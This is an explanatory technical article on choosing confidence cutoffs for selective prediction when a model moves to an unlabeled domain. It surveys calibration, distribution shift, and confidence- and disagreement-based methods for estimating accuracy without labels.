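# Setting abstention thresholds on a new domain without labels

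## Choosing a confidence cutoff for a domain without labels

Selective prediction lets a machine learning model decline to answer. The model attaches a confidence score to each answer, and the system withholds answers that score below a cutoff. The user gives up some answers in exchange for fewer wrong ones. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces the idea to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, and names medical diagnosis and bioinformatics as fields that often need it. Developers now apply this method to large language models, which can state false answers as fluently as true ones.

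Choosing the cutoff is difficult without labeled examples, meaning questions with known right answers. A user who has them can try several cutoffs and count the errors each lets through, but the counts hold only for the source domain, where the examples came from. Often the user then moves the model to a new target domain that has only unlabeled inputs. The old cutoff may let through far more errors there, and the user has no right answers to check against. Several lines of research try to estimate a model's accuracy on such a domain from the unlabeled inputs alone. If the estimates are good enough, users might also be able to reset the cutoff with them.

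### Scores, coverage and selective risk

The model answers an input x when the confidence score of its answer, s(x), is at least the cutoff τ, and abstains otherwise. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and a common confidence score for it is the highest probability it gives to any label. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) calls this score the softmax response.

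Language models offer more ways to measure confidence, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The simplest is the log-probability of the generated answer. A developer can also prompt the model to judge whether its own answer is true, or sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree. Another option is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right.

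Two quantities describe what a cutoff does. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers:

c(τ) = P[s(x) ≥ τ]

Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs:

R(τ) = P[wrong and s(x) ≥ τ] / P[s(x) ≥ τ]

Raising τ lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible τ gives the risk-coverage curve. An ideal score would rank every right answer above every wrong one, so the curve would stay at zero until the right answers ran out. A score unrelated to correctness would give a flat curve at the model's ordinary error rate. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) point out in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that only the order of the scores affects the curve. Doubling every score, for example, would change the cutoff but not the curve.

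A single point on the curve can mislead, and Zhang and colleagues give an example. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to just 4.95%, against 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain. A fair comparison measures both models' accuracy at the same coverage, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

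### Setting the cutoff with labels

Let α be the target error rate, the highest selective risk the user will accept. The standard rule is to choose the lowest cutoff that keeps the error rate among answered source examples at or below α, because a lower cutoff means more answers. The table below shows an invented example with 1,000 labeled source questions.

| Cutoff τ | Answered | Wrong | Selective risk |
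|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 750 | 60 | 8% |
| none | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

With α = 5%, the rule picks a cutoff of 0.8. Many of the 600 answered questions have scores well above 0.8, so this cutoff does not mean an error rate of 20%.

Even when the domain never changes, the rule can select a cutoff that passed by luck. Each extra answer can raise or lower the selective risk. After 30 errors in 600 answers, one more right answer lowers it to 4.99%, and one more wrong answer raises it to 5.16%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, expresses this as a running total. In essence, each accepted right answer subtracts α, each accepted wrong answer adds 1 − α, and the cutoff passes if the total is zero or less. At α = 5%, one error offsets 19 right answers. Because the total rises and falls as the cutoff is lowered,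 it can dip below zero by luck at some low cutoff, which the rule then selects. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an exact case in which a closely related rule exceeds α even though the labeled and future questions come from the same distribution.

One repair, from Angelopoulos, bounds the possible overshoot by how far the chosen cutoff moves when one example is removed from the sample. This movement should be small when the scores rank answers reasonably well. Another, from Lin and Dong (2026) in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, requires the balance to pass, with a small safety margin, at the chosen cutoff and at every stricter one. With a target error rate of 15%, they measured 14.3% on a set of conversational questions, keeping 46.2%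 of the answers, and 13.8% on a set of medical questions, keeping 58.7%. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of a large labeled sample.

Geifman and El-Yaniv instead use an upper bound on the true error rate, the highest rate at which so few observed errors would still be plausible. They lower the cutoff only while that bound stays under α. In the table, 30 errors in 600 answers are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.3% at 90% confidence, so the cutoff of 0.8 would fail this stricter test, while 0.9, with a bound of about 4.4%, would pass. This calculation omits the further correction needed when searching over many cutoffs. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they requested six error rates from 1% to 6%, and the classifier met all six on held-out images. At a requested 2%, it answered 84.7% of the images and got 1.5% of those wrong.

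All of these repairs deal with random variation in the labeled sample. They assume that the labeled examples and future inputs come from the same distribution, or at least are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new domain violates that assumption, however large the source sample is.

### The same cutoff on a new domain

The user then applies the 0.8 cutoff to 1,000 unlabeled questions from a target domain, and the model answers 500 of them. If 25 of those answers are wrong, the selective risk is still 5%. If 125 are wrong, it is 25%, five times what the user agreed to accept. Without labels, the user can't tell these cases apart, because the questions, answers and scores are the same in both.

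The fall from 600 answers to 500 does not show whether the cutoff still keeps errors within 5%. The new questions may be harder, and the scores may have dropped just enough to screen out the extra mistakes, or too little. The cutoff could also be stricter than necessary. If only 5 of the 500 answers were wrong, the user could lower it and answer more questions while keeping errors within 5%.

Selective risk is the share of inputs that the model answers and gets wrong, divided by the share it answers, P[s(x) ≥ τ]. The user can measure the denominator on the target domain at every cutoff τ without labels, but measuring the numerator requires them. A method for setting the cutoff without labels must therefore use other information to estimate the numerator or a reliable upper bound on it.

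*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) lists the other information that is usually available: the model itself, labeled source examples held out from training, and unlabeled inputs from the target domain. Some methods also use other models trained for the same task. Labeling a sample of the target domain would solve the problem directly, but Garg and colleagues note that this is slow and expensive, especially when the domain keeps changing. They aim to estimate overall accuracy, the share of all target inputs that the model would get right if it never abstained. The user of a selective system instead wants the lowest cutoff at which selective risk on the target domain is at most α.

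### Calibration and temperature scaling

Much of this research relies on reading confidence scores as probabilities. A model is calibrated if the answers that it gives with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. In symbols,

P[correct | s(x) = p] = p for every p.

If a calibrated model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 of the answers should be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the neural networks of that time were mostly overconfident, and that a simple correction removed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

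The correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw output scores by one number T before turning them into probabilities. For a question with two possible answers and raw scores of 3 and 0, the model's confidence in the leading answer is e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%. With T = 2, the scores become 1.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to about 82%. The leading answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but a cutoff chosen before scaling no longer applies. Guo and colleagues choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct answers in a held-out labeled set. For one image classifier with 100 classes, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. They assume that the held-out set and the test set come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted on the source domain is not guaranteed to work on the target domain.

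A model can also be well calibrated without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. A model that gets 80% of questions right and reports a confidence of 0.8 every time is perfectly calibrated, but no cutoff can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so it can only answer everything or nothing. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) make the same point in *Calibrated Selective Classification* about a predictor that always outputs the average outcome.

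### Kinds of shift

Whether a cutoff chosen on the source domain still works on the new domain depends on what changes between them. Here x is an input and y is its correct label, or its correct answer if the input is a question.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each label given an input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a quiz model might get far more questions about sport on the target domain than on the source, while the right answer to each question stays the same. This shift alone can raise the error rate among answered questions at a given cutoff. Suppose the 600 answered source questions were half geography and half sport, with error rates of 2% and 8%, which gives the 30 errors in the table. If 450 of the 500 answered target questions are about sport and the two error rates hold, the model makes 37 errors, a selective risk of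 7.4%.

Label shift is a change in the proportions of the labels, p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the share whose right answer is "yes" might fall from 60% to 30%, while the kinds of questions within each class don't change. Covariate shift and label shift can be hard to tell apart in practice, since both alter the inputs the user sees, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between them subtle.

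The third possibility is a change in the labeling rule, p(y | x), called concept shift. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates distribution shift with the question "Which team does Messi play for?", put to a model whose training ended before 2023. The example fits the definition of concept shift because the wording is unchanged but the right answer has moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. In pure concept shift the inputs do not change, so the unlabeled data from the two domains match. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, because nothing in the original training can prepare the model for an arbitrary new rule.

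Several of these changes can occur at once in a deployed system. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route customer messages. Over time, new products and new phrasing appear in the messages, and how often each option is correct changes. Some requests fit none of the options, and operators reword or reorder the list. Saeed and colleagues certify a separate cutoff for each domain with labels, and state that no such guarantee is possible for shifts not yet seen. Garg and colleagues proved that estimating accuracy without labels is also impossible in general without some assumption about the shift.

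### Four approaches to the missing labels

Researchers have proposed four ways to make up for the missing labels. One is to trust the model's own confidence, usually after adjusting it on the source domain. Another is to run several models on the target inputs and infer errors from their disagreements, since conflicting answers to a question with one right answer cannot both be correct. A third is to measure how agreement between models changes from the source domain to the target, and to extrapolate the change in their accuracy from it. The fourth and most cautious is to accept an estimate only with a stated assumption about the shift, or to give only an upper bound on the error. The dispute between these approaches is partly about whether overall accuracy, which is what they usually estimate, is enough to set a cutoff, and about how well cutoffs have held up when language models changed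 domain. It is also about which shifts produce a wrong estimate while the unlabeled data look normal, and whether any check without labels can detect the problem.

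## The case for the model's own confidence

A model already produces a confidence score for every target question it answers. If the scores relate to correctness in the same way on the source and target domains, the user can use them to estimate accuracy on the target without labeling anything or training a second model. The methods differ in how much of that relation must stay the same. The simplest works only if the average score on the target equals the accuracy there. Others work if the size of the model's overconfidence, or the position of a single threshold, is the same on both domains.

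The first three methods share one invented example. A model answers 1,000 labeled source questions with accuracy A_S = 0.80 and mean confidence C_S = 0.88. On 1,000 unlabeled target questions, its mean confidence is C_T = 0.81. Every formula estimates A_T, the accuracy on the target.

### Average confidence and its correction

The average confidence method takes the mean score as the accuracy:

A_T ≈ C_T

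This is correct for a calibrated model, because its mean confidence over all answers equals the share that are right. The method can also succeed with a poorly calibrated model if overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. In the example, the method predicts 81%, which should make the user suspicious, because the model was 8 points too confident on the source and the prediction implies that it became slightly more accurate on a domain where it is less sure of its answers.

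*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) measured how far off such estimates are. The study applied 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, to natural variations on it, such as video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 9.2 points. That error was under 5 points on the video frames but much larger on sketches and renditions.

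Their correction, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in confidence from the source accuracy:

A_T ≈ A_S − (C_S − C_T)

The sign is easy to get wrong. Guillory and colleagues define the difference as source confidence minus target confidence, so a fall in confidence counts as positive and lowers the estimate. Garg and colleagues mix accuracy with error in their printed versions of both formulas. In the example, confidence fell by 7 points, so the predicted accuracy is 80 − 7 = 73%. The formula is equivalent to C_T − (C_S − A_S), which subtracts the 8 points of overconfidence seen on the source from the target confidence of 81%. The estimate is therefore exact if the model is overconfident by the same number of points on both domains, even if it is badly calibrated on each.

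On the natural image shifts, this subtraction cut the average error from 9.2 points to 7.2. Guillory and colleagues cut it to 5.0 by fitting a regression that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence, but the regression requires labeled examples from other shifted domains, which they made by corrupting images artificially. The correction did not help with one classifier whose training had included synthetic corruptions, and it made the estimates worse on two of eight synthetic shifts, both of them types of blur.

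Temperature scaling on the source removes most of the difference between the two methods. It brings mean source confidence close to source accuracy, so little overconfidence is left to subtract. A scaled model can still become overconfident on the target, and then both methods overestimate accuracy by about the same amount.

### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, replaces the average with a count. Garg and colleagues introduced it in 2022. The user first finds a threshold t on the labeled source examples, such that the share of answers scoring below t equals the source error rate:

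P_S[s(x) < t] = 1 − A_S

The predicted accuracy on the target is then the share of target answers that score at or above the same t:

A_T ≈ P_T[s(x) ≥ t]

In the example, the source error rate is 20%, so t is the score with 200 of the 1,000 source answers below it. If 350 of the 1,000 target answers fall below t, ATC predicts an accuracy of 65%.

| Method | Calculation | Predicted target accuracy |
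|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.81 | 81% |
| Difference of confidences | 0.80 − (0.88 − 0.81) | 73% |
| ATC | 1 − 0.35 | 65% |

The three predictions differ by up to 16 points, even though they come from the same model and the same unlabeled questions. This can happen when confidence in many target answers drops from just above t to just below it. Each drop lowers the mean confidence only slightly, but ATC counts each of these answers as a full error.

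ATC does not assume that every answer above t is right and every answer below it wrong. Its error is the difference between two kinds of misjudged answers:

estimate − A_T = P_T[wrong and s(x) ≥ t] − P_T[right and s(x) < t]

ATC sets t so that, on the source, as many right answers score below it as wrong answers score above it. The estimate is right on the target if these two numbers are also equal there. Suppose 130 of the 350 low-scoring target answers are right. If 130 of the 650 high-scoring answers are wrong, the true accuracy is 65%, which matches ATC's estimate. If 180 of them are wrong, the true accuracy is 60%, and the estimate is 5 points too high.

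The score s can be the highest probability, as before, or the negative entropy, Σ p_j log p_j, where p_j is the probability that the model gives to class j. Negative entropy is highest when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class, and it also reflects how the rest is spread over the other classes. With two classes, both scores rank the answers identically and temperature scaling preserves the ranking, so neither the choice of score nor the scaling changes the ATC estimate. With more classes, temperature scaling can reorder the answers and change the estimate.

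The method takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the scores and finding t takes one pass through the sorted source scores. A small source sample adds some uncertainty. For the case with no shift, Garg and colleagues prove a bound that puts the estimate within about 8.6 percentage points of the true accuracy with 90% probability given 1,000 labeled examples, and within 2.7 points given 10,000.

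### How accurate the estimates have been

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text classification. The images included handwritten digits, satellite pictures and microscope images of cells, and most of the image models were standard DenseNet and ResNet networks. For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews and to detect toxic online comments. They hid the target labels from the estimators and used them only to compute the true accuracy. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimates in percentage points, before and after temperature scaling on the source. The ATC column uses negative entropy.

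| Target domains | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.13 → 6.02 | 8.13 → 5.76 | 2.06 → 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 24.62 → 8.51 | 13.55 → 7.90 | 2.61 → 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 16.50 → 11.91 | 13.87 → 11.08 | 4.21 → 3.87 |
| Digits from other collections | 21.17 → 14.81 | 20.19 → 14.56 | 3.14 → 3.50 |
| Satellite images, later years and single regions | 33.53 → 12.84 | 5.94 → 4.45 | 3.02 → 2.72 |
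| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 8.01 → 2.38 | 2.40 → 2.28 | 1.60 → 1.59 |
| Online comments, by group mentioned | 16.76 → 11.03 | 13.31 → 10.99 | 7.14 → 7.14 |

These are the best results for the confidence approach. ATC's average error was 0.80 points on natural ImageNet shifts and 1.59 points on Amazon reviews. With an accuracy near 70%, a user would have to label about 2,000 target examples to match the first figure and about 500 to match the second. ATC without temperature scaling was more accurate in every row than the other two methods with it. Scaling usually helped ATC a little, but it nearly doubled the error on corrupted ImageNet images. The errors were much larger, up to about 18 points, when the target contained kinds of objects absent from training.

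Later comparisons are more mixed. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same estimators on 18 groups of image shifts, using models saved at different stages of training. ATC's average error was about 8.5 points, against 12.3 for average confidence and 12.7 for difference of confidences. The order reversed on digits, where average confidence was off by 2.0 points and ATC with the highest probability by 10.3. Garg and colleagues had measured 14.8 for average confidence and 2.4 for ATC after scaling, but the two studies used different networks and training stages. ATC is the most accurate of the three on average, but it may not keep that advantage on a different set of models.

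### Calibration on the source and the target

The main objection to confidence estimates is that a model calibrated on the source is seldom calibrated on a new domain. Garg and colleagues themselves raise it against average confidence and difference of confidences. On their satellite images, average confidence was still wrong by 12.84 points after temperature scaling, with a standard deviation of 12.06 between training runs.

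ATC does not treat the scores as probabilities. If the same order-preserving distortion affects the scores on both domains, t shifts with them and the estimate stays the same. A distortion on the target alone changes the estimate only if it moves answers across t. For example, suppose t is below 0.90 and the model's confidence in an answer is 0.97 when it should be 0.90. Average confidence rises, but ATC counts the answer once either way. The method needs only that, on the target, as many wrong answers score above t as correct answers score below it.

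Garg and colleagues analyze a toy model with two labels and two features to show how t can stay stable. The reliable feature always has the same sign as the label, and its size varies evenly over a fixed range. The spurious feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the label only some of the time, as a grassy background often accompanies a cow. A classifier that has learned to use both features will make mistakes when they conflict. The shift changes only how often the spurious feature matches the label.

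In an invented example, the size of the reliable feature varies from 0.2 to 2.2, and the classifier adds the two features with equal weight. The sign of the sum z determines the answer, and the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)), which grows with |z|.

- When the features agree, |z| is at least 1.2, and the answer is always right.
- When they conflict, the answer is wrong if the reliable feature is smaller than 1, which happens 40% of the time.

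Suppose the features agree in 90% of source examples. The source error rate is then 40% of the remaining 10%, or 4%. The threshold t with 4% of source answers below it lies at |z| = 0.4, a confidence of about 0.60. The answers below t all come from conflicting examples and make up 40% of those examples. Half of these answers are right, and an equal number of wrong answers lie above t, so the misjudgments cancel.

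On a target where the features agree only half the time, the error rate rises to 20%. The share of answers below t also rises to 20%, because the sizes of the groups have changed but the scores within each group have not. ATC therefore predicts the true accuracy of 80%, while average confidence predicts 76% and difference of confidences 85%. Garg and colleagues prove that the same t works for any mix of the two groups, for every linear classifier of this kind that gives the reliable feature a positive weight. The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how many labeled source examples come from the group where the errors occur.

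In the toy model, t can remain valid under a shift that changes both accuracy and calibration. This is not true of every shift, since narrowing the range of the reliable feature on the target is enough to make ATC overestimate accuracy. The reply to the objection therefore replaces one assumption with a weaker one, but the user still cannot check the weaker assumption without labels.

### Using the expected class proportions

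When confidence estimates are wrong, they are usually too high. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) explain why and propose a correction in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*. Average confidence is the mean of the highest class probability the model assigns to each input. No other choice of labels could give a higher average, so using it amounts to making the most optimistic assumption about the true labels that the probabilities allow.

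Suppose a source domain is half "yes" and half "no", and on 100 target inputs the model answers "yes" 80 times and "no" 20 times, always with a confidence of 0.9. Average confidence predicts 90% accuracy. But if the target is also half "yes", at least 30 of the "yes" answers must be wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 70%. Lu and colleagues call the difference between the predicted and true label proportions pseudo-label shift. In their experiments on corrupted images, average confidence was further from the true accuracy when this shift was larger.

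Their estimator, confidence optimal transport, assumes that the target has the same class proportions as the source. It assigns a label to each target input so that the labels have those proportions overall, and chooses the assignment that agrees best with the model's probabilities. The estimate is the average probability that the model gives to the assigned labels:

A_T ≈ max over allowed assignments of the mean of p(assigned label | x)

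In the example, 50 inputs must receive "yes" and 50 must receive "no". The best assignment keeps the model's answer for 70 inputs, at a probability of 0.9 each, and overrules 30 "yes" answers, at 0.1 each. The estimate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. It can never be higher than average confidence, because it is limited to a smaller set of assignments. If the proportions are stable, the estimated error rate is at least half the pseudo-label shift, so a model whose predictions are badly skewed can't receive a near-perfect estimate. One minus the estimate is an optimal transport distance, the least total cost of moving one distribution onto another, where the cost for each input is one minus the probability of its assigned label.

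A second version uses a threshold, as ATC does. It sets a cost threshold so that the share of source inputs at or above it equals the source error rate, then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs at or above the same threshold. The estimates had an average error of 1.42 points on corrupted ImageNet images, against 3.41 for ATC with negative entropy, and 1.70 against 3.37 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Matching 10,000 inputs took about ten seconds, so the correction is slower than ATC but still fast.

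The thresholded version compared less favorably on the two text datasets. On Amazon reviews, ATC's error was slightly lower, at 1.54 points against 2.01. On the online comments, where the class proportions do change, the thresholded version was off by 4.68 points and plain average confidence by 1.54. Garg and colleagues measured a much larger error for average confidence, 11.03 points, on the same dataset with the same kind of model. They scored the estimators on separate groups of comments, divided by the demographic identities mentioned, and a different choice of target groups may account for much of the gap.

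The correction made its largest difference in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), which applied the same analysis to neural networks that detect ships and buoys in radar echoes from the sea surface. Zang, Lin and colleagues trained each of eight detectors on one recording and tested it on 70 others, made at different times in calmer or rougher seas. They then grouped the tests by true error rate and weighted each group equally, so that badly degraded detectors counted as much as good ones.

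| Method | Average error, two classes | Average error, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.17 | 38.28 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.45 | 35.11 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 27.09 | 31.41 |
| Optimal transport | 3.76 | 9.51 |
| Optimal transport with threshold | 2.17 | 6.20 |

The detectors stayed confident while their errors rose, and the estimates from average confidence and ATC were least accurate when the detectors performed worst. This is strong evidence against relying on a stable t alone. The setting also favors optimal transport, because Zang and colleagues assume that the proportions of sea clutter and targets barely change between recordings. A user who knows that the proportions in a domain are this stable can easily add that knowledge to the confidence scores, but a user who doesn't know this may do worse than with the raw average, as the online comments show.

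### Adding a broadly trained model

All of these methods depend on the scores of one model, which may have learned the wrong patterns from its source data. Li and colleagues keep the confidence scores and the threshold but add the predictions of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. They use CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with text descriptions and can classify images without training on the task.

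CLIP's raw probabilities are almost evenly spread over the classes, so the method first fits a temperature that brings them as close as possible to the original model's probabilities on the unlabeled target images. It then averages the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model. Finally, it scores each image by how well the original model's probabilities match this average and applies a threshold fitted on the source data, as in ATC.

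Over the 18 groups of shifts, the average error was 6.53 points with CLIP and 7.32 with SigLIP, compared with 6.72 for the thresholded version of optimal transport and about 8.5 for ATC. CLIP helped most on natural shifts of CIFAR-10, where the error was 2.14 points, against 12.00 for ATC using the highest probability. On corrupted images from 200 ImageNet classes, CLIP made the error larger, at 9.98 points against 3.36. The method had the smallest error on only 6 of the 18 groups.

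Further tests by Li and colleagues suggest that the foundation model accounts for only part of the gain. When they replaced its probabilities with random ones, the average error was 8.10 points, still slightly below ATC's. When they treated CLIP's answers as the true labels, the error was 10.32 points, so CLIP's knowledge alone was not enough. Fitting the temperature was not essential either, since SigLIP had a lower error with a fixed temperature (5.65 points) than with the fitted one. Li and colleagues tested only images and leave language to future work.

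### Confidence in language models

In principle, ATC can use any score that tends to be higher for right answers, including the log-probability of a generated answer or the output of a probe. If the score is the share of sampled answers that agree, however, it can take only a few values when the user draws, for example, ten samples per question. The share of source answers scoring below t then changes in jumps and may never equal the source error rate. Optimal transport is harder to apply, since open-ended questions have no fixed list of classes whose proportions could stay the same.

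Some direct evidence suggests that a language model's average confidence is informative about its performance on a new task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models on predictions from tables of data, without training them on the task. GPT-4o's average confidence on a task's unlabeled examples correlated strongly with its performance on that task, and the spread of its scores was also a strong signal. Its predictions of its own performance from a task description were less informative. Performance here means how well the model ranked positive cases above negative ones, so these results do not show that its average confidence would match its accuracy.

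The same limit applies to *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025). Its method predicts which answers in a new text dataset are wrong and takes the remaining share as the accuracy, much as ATC does. The study evaluates these estimates by whether they rank the datasets correctly, so an estimator that was 20 points too high on every dataset would get a perfect score. Ranking is useful for deciding which domain to label first, but a user with a target error rate also needs the accuracy estimates themselves to be right.

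Other recent work improves the scores themselves without target labels. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trained a probe to recognize right answers in one language and applied it to languages without labels. The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones, mostly using the model's middle layers, but it weakened as the new language grew more distant from the original. This supports the view that part of a model's confidence signal is independent of the domain. It also suggests that a t fitted on one language would be safest for closely related ones.

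*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a method that estimates a reasoning model's confidence in a single response using self-consistency, the share of repeated attempts at a question that reach the same final answer. The user can measure self-consistency on unlabeled questions. It tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, though it is not a probability of being right. Unlike temperature scaling, the method needs no labels, so a user could fit it on questions from the target domain itself.

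A model's own confidence can mislead when the model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured this effect with a system that stores earlier questions and whether the model got them right, then looks up similar ones to judge a new answer. When the model's own majority answers replaced the true labels, the system recorded confident wrong answers as correct. On questions where the majority was wrong, the system's confidence was 0.13 to 0.25 higher than with true labels. Labels from a separate language model that never saw the answer key worked almost as well as the true labels and matched them in 91% of cases.

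## The case for disagreement between models

When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong. This holds on any domain, however poorly calibrated the models' confidence scores are. Disagreement is therefore stronger evidence of an error than a low score, which can also accompany a right answer. Comparing models requires only their answers, so it also works when a provider keeps the scores and weights private.

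The same logic gives a lower bound on the error. If two models disagree on 18% of the target questions, their error rates must add up to at least 18%, so at least one of them is wrong on 9% or more. Disagreement alone gives no upper bound, because both models can give the same wrong answer.

### Errors that agreement hides

The table shows invented results for models A and B on 1,000 questions from each of two target domains.

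| Outcome | What the user sees | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Agreement | 760 | 660 |
| Only A right | Disagreement | 60 | 60 |
| Only B right | Disagreement | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong, different answers | Disagreement | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong, same answer | Agreement | 60 | 160 |

The models disagree on 180 of the 1,000 questions in each target domain, a rate of 18%. In the first domain, each model makes 180 errors, so the disagreement rate happens to equal the error rate. In the second, each makes 280 errors, an error rate of 28%. Both models give the same wrong answer on the extra 100 questions, and without labels these look the same as questions that both got right.

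Let D be the share of questions on which the models disagree, W_d the share on which both are wrong with different answers, and W_s the share on which both give the same wrong answer. Then

average error = (D + W_d) / 2 + W_s

Disagreement equals the average error only if W_s is half the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. The first target, with 60 shared errors and 120 questions that exactly one model got right, meets this condition, but the second does not.

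Hidden errors also affect a system that answers only when its two models agree. In the example, its coverage is 82% on both targets, but its selective risk is 7.3% (60/820) on the first and 19.5% (160/820) on the second.

### When disagreement equals error

Two models that each have an error rate of ε can disagree on any share of inputs from 0 to 2ε. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal reported that pairs of neural networks trained on separate datasets disagreed about as often as each was wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this nearly holds even when both networks are trained on the same data and only the randomness in training differs.

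In one experiment, researchers used several methods to train image classifiers, with 100 copies per method and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images per copy. When the copies had different training images and different starting weights, error averaged 33.6% and disagreement 34.8%. When only the starting weights differed, error averaged 33.7% and disagreement 30.7%. The second result is more surprising, because one might expect networks trained on the same images to make the same mistakes.

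Disagreement between training runs is higher than the error on many images and lower on many others, and the differences cancel out over the whole set. This overall match therefore can't be explained by every run getting the easy images right and guessing at random on the hard ones, because disagreement would then equal error on each image.

Jiang and colleagues explain the cancellation by calibration. They treat all the networks that a training procedure could produce as one ensemble. Let v_k(x) be the share of training runs that give input x the label k. The ensemble is class-wise calibrated on a domain if

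P[y = k | v_k(x) = q] = q for every class k and every share q.

The expected disagreement between two random runs on a domain equals the expected error of one run there if the share of runs that choose a label matches how often that label is right. For example, among the inputs that 80% of runs label "yes", the right label must be "yes" 80% of the time.

The proof is short for two classes. Take all the inputs that a share q of the runs label "yes".

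- **Disagreement.** Two random runs differ if the first answers "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse. The probability is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
- **Error.** By calibration, a share q of these inputs really are "yes", and a random run gets them wrong with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q are "no", and a random run gets them wrong with probability q. The total is again 2q(1 − q).

The two rates match within every such group and therefore over the whole domain. With q = 0.8, both are 32%. Calibration means that the right labels in each group have the same mix as the answers, so a run differs from the truth as often, on average, as it differs from another run.

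The theorem also holds under a weaker condition, class-aggregated calibration, which averages over the classes:

Σ_k P[y = k and v_k(x) = q] / Σ_k P[v_k(x) = q] = q for every q.

If an ensemble violates this condition, the gap between expected disagreement and expected error is at most its class-aggregated calibration error. This is the sum of the differences between the two sides over all values of q, each weighted by how often that value occurs. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the bound was loose, at 4.4 percentage points for an actual gap of 1.2. The theorem does not explain why training produces a calibrated ensemble, or why the disagreement between a single pair of networks is usually so close to the average over many pairs.

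### Checking calibration on the target

The theorem allows the target to differ from the source, but the ensemble must be calibrated on the target. Suppose that 80% of the runs label each input in a group of target inputs "yes", but "yes" is correct for only 60% of them. Two runs chosen at random disagree 32% of the time, but the average error rate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular because a user needs target labels to check the calibration, and could use those labels to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this point and list it among their caveats.

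The user could instead assume that calibration carries over from the source. Kirsch and Gal tested this by running 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on the shifted set. Calibration is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is also when the user most needs a good estimate.

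Kirsch and Gal also rewrite the expected disagreement as

1 − E[Σ_k v_k(x)²]

This is the error rate the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true label probabilities. With an 80–20 split, it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 32%, as before. Plain disagreement is therefore another confidence estimate, based on vote shares instead of one model's scores. It can still be more accurate than average confidence, since ensembles tend to be better calibrated than single networks, but it also assumes that confidence means the same thing on a new domain.

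One experiment supports using disagreement between models. Error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two stayed nearly constant. Calibration cannot explain this, because it worsened over the same range.

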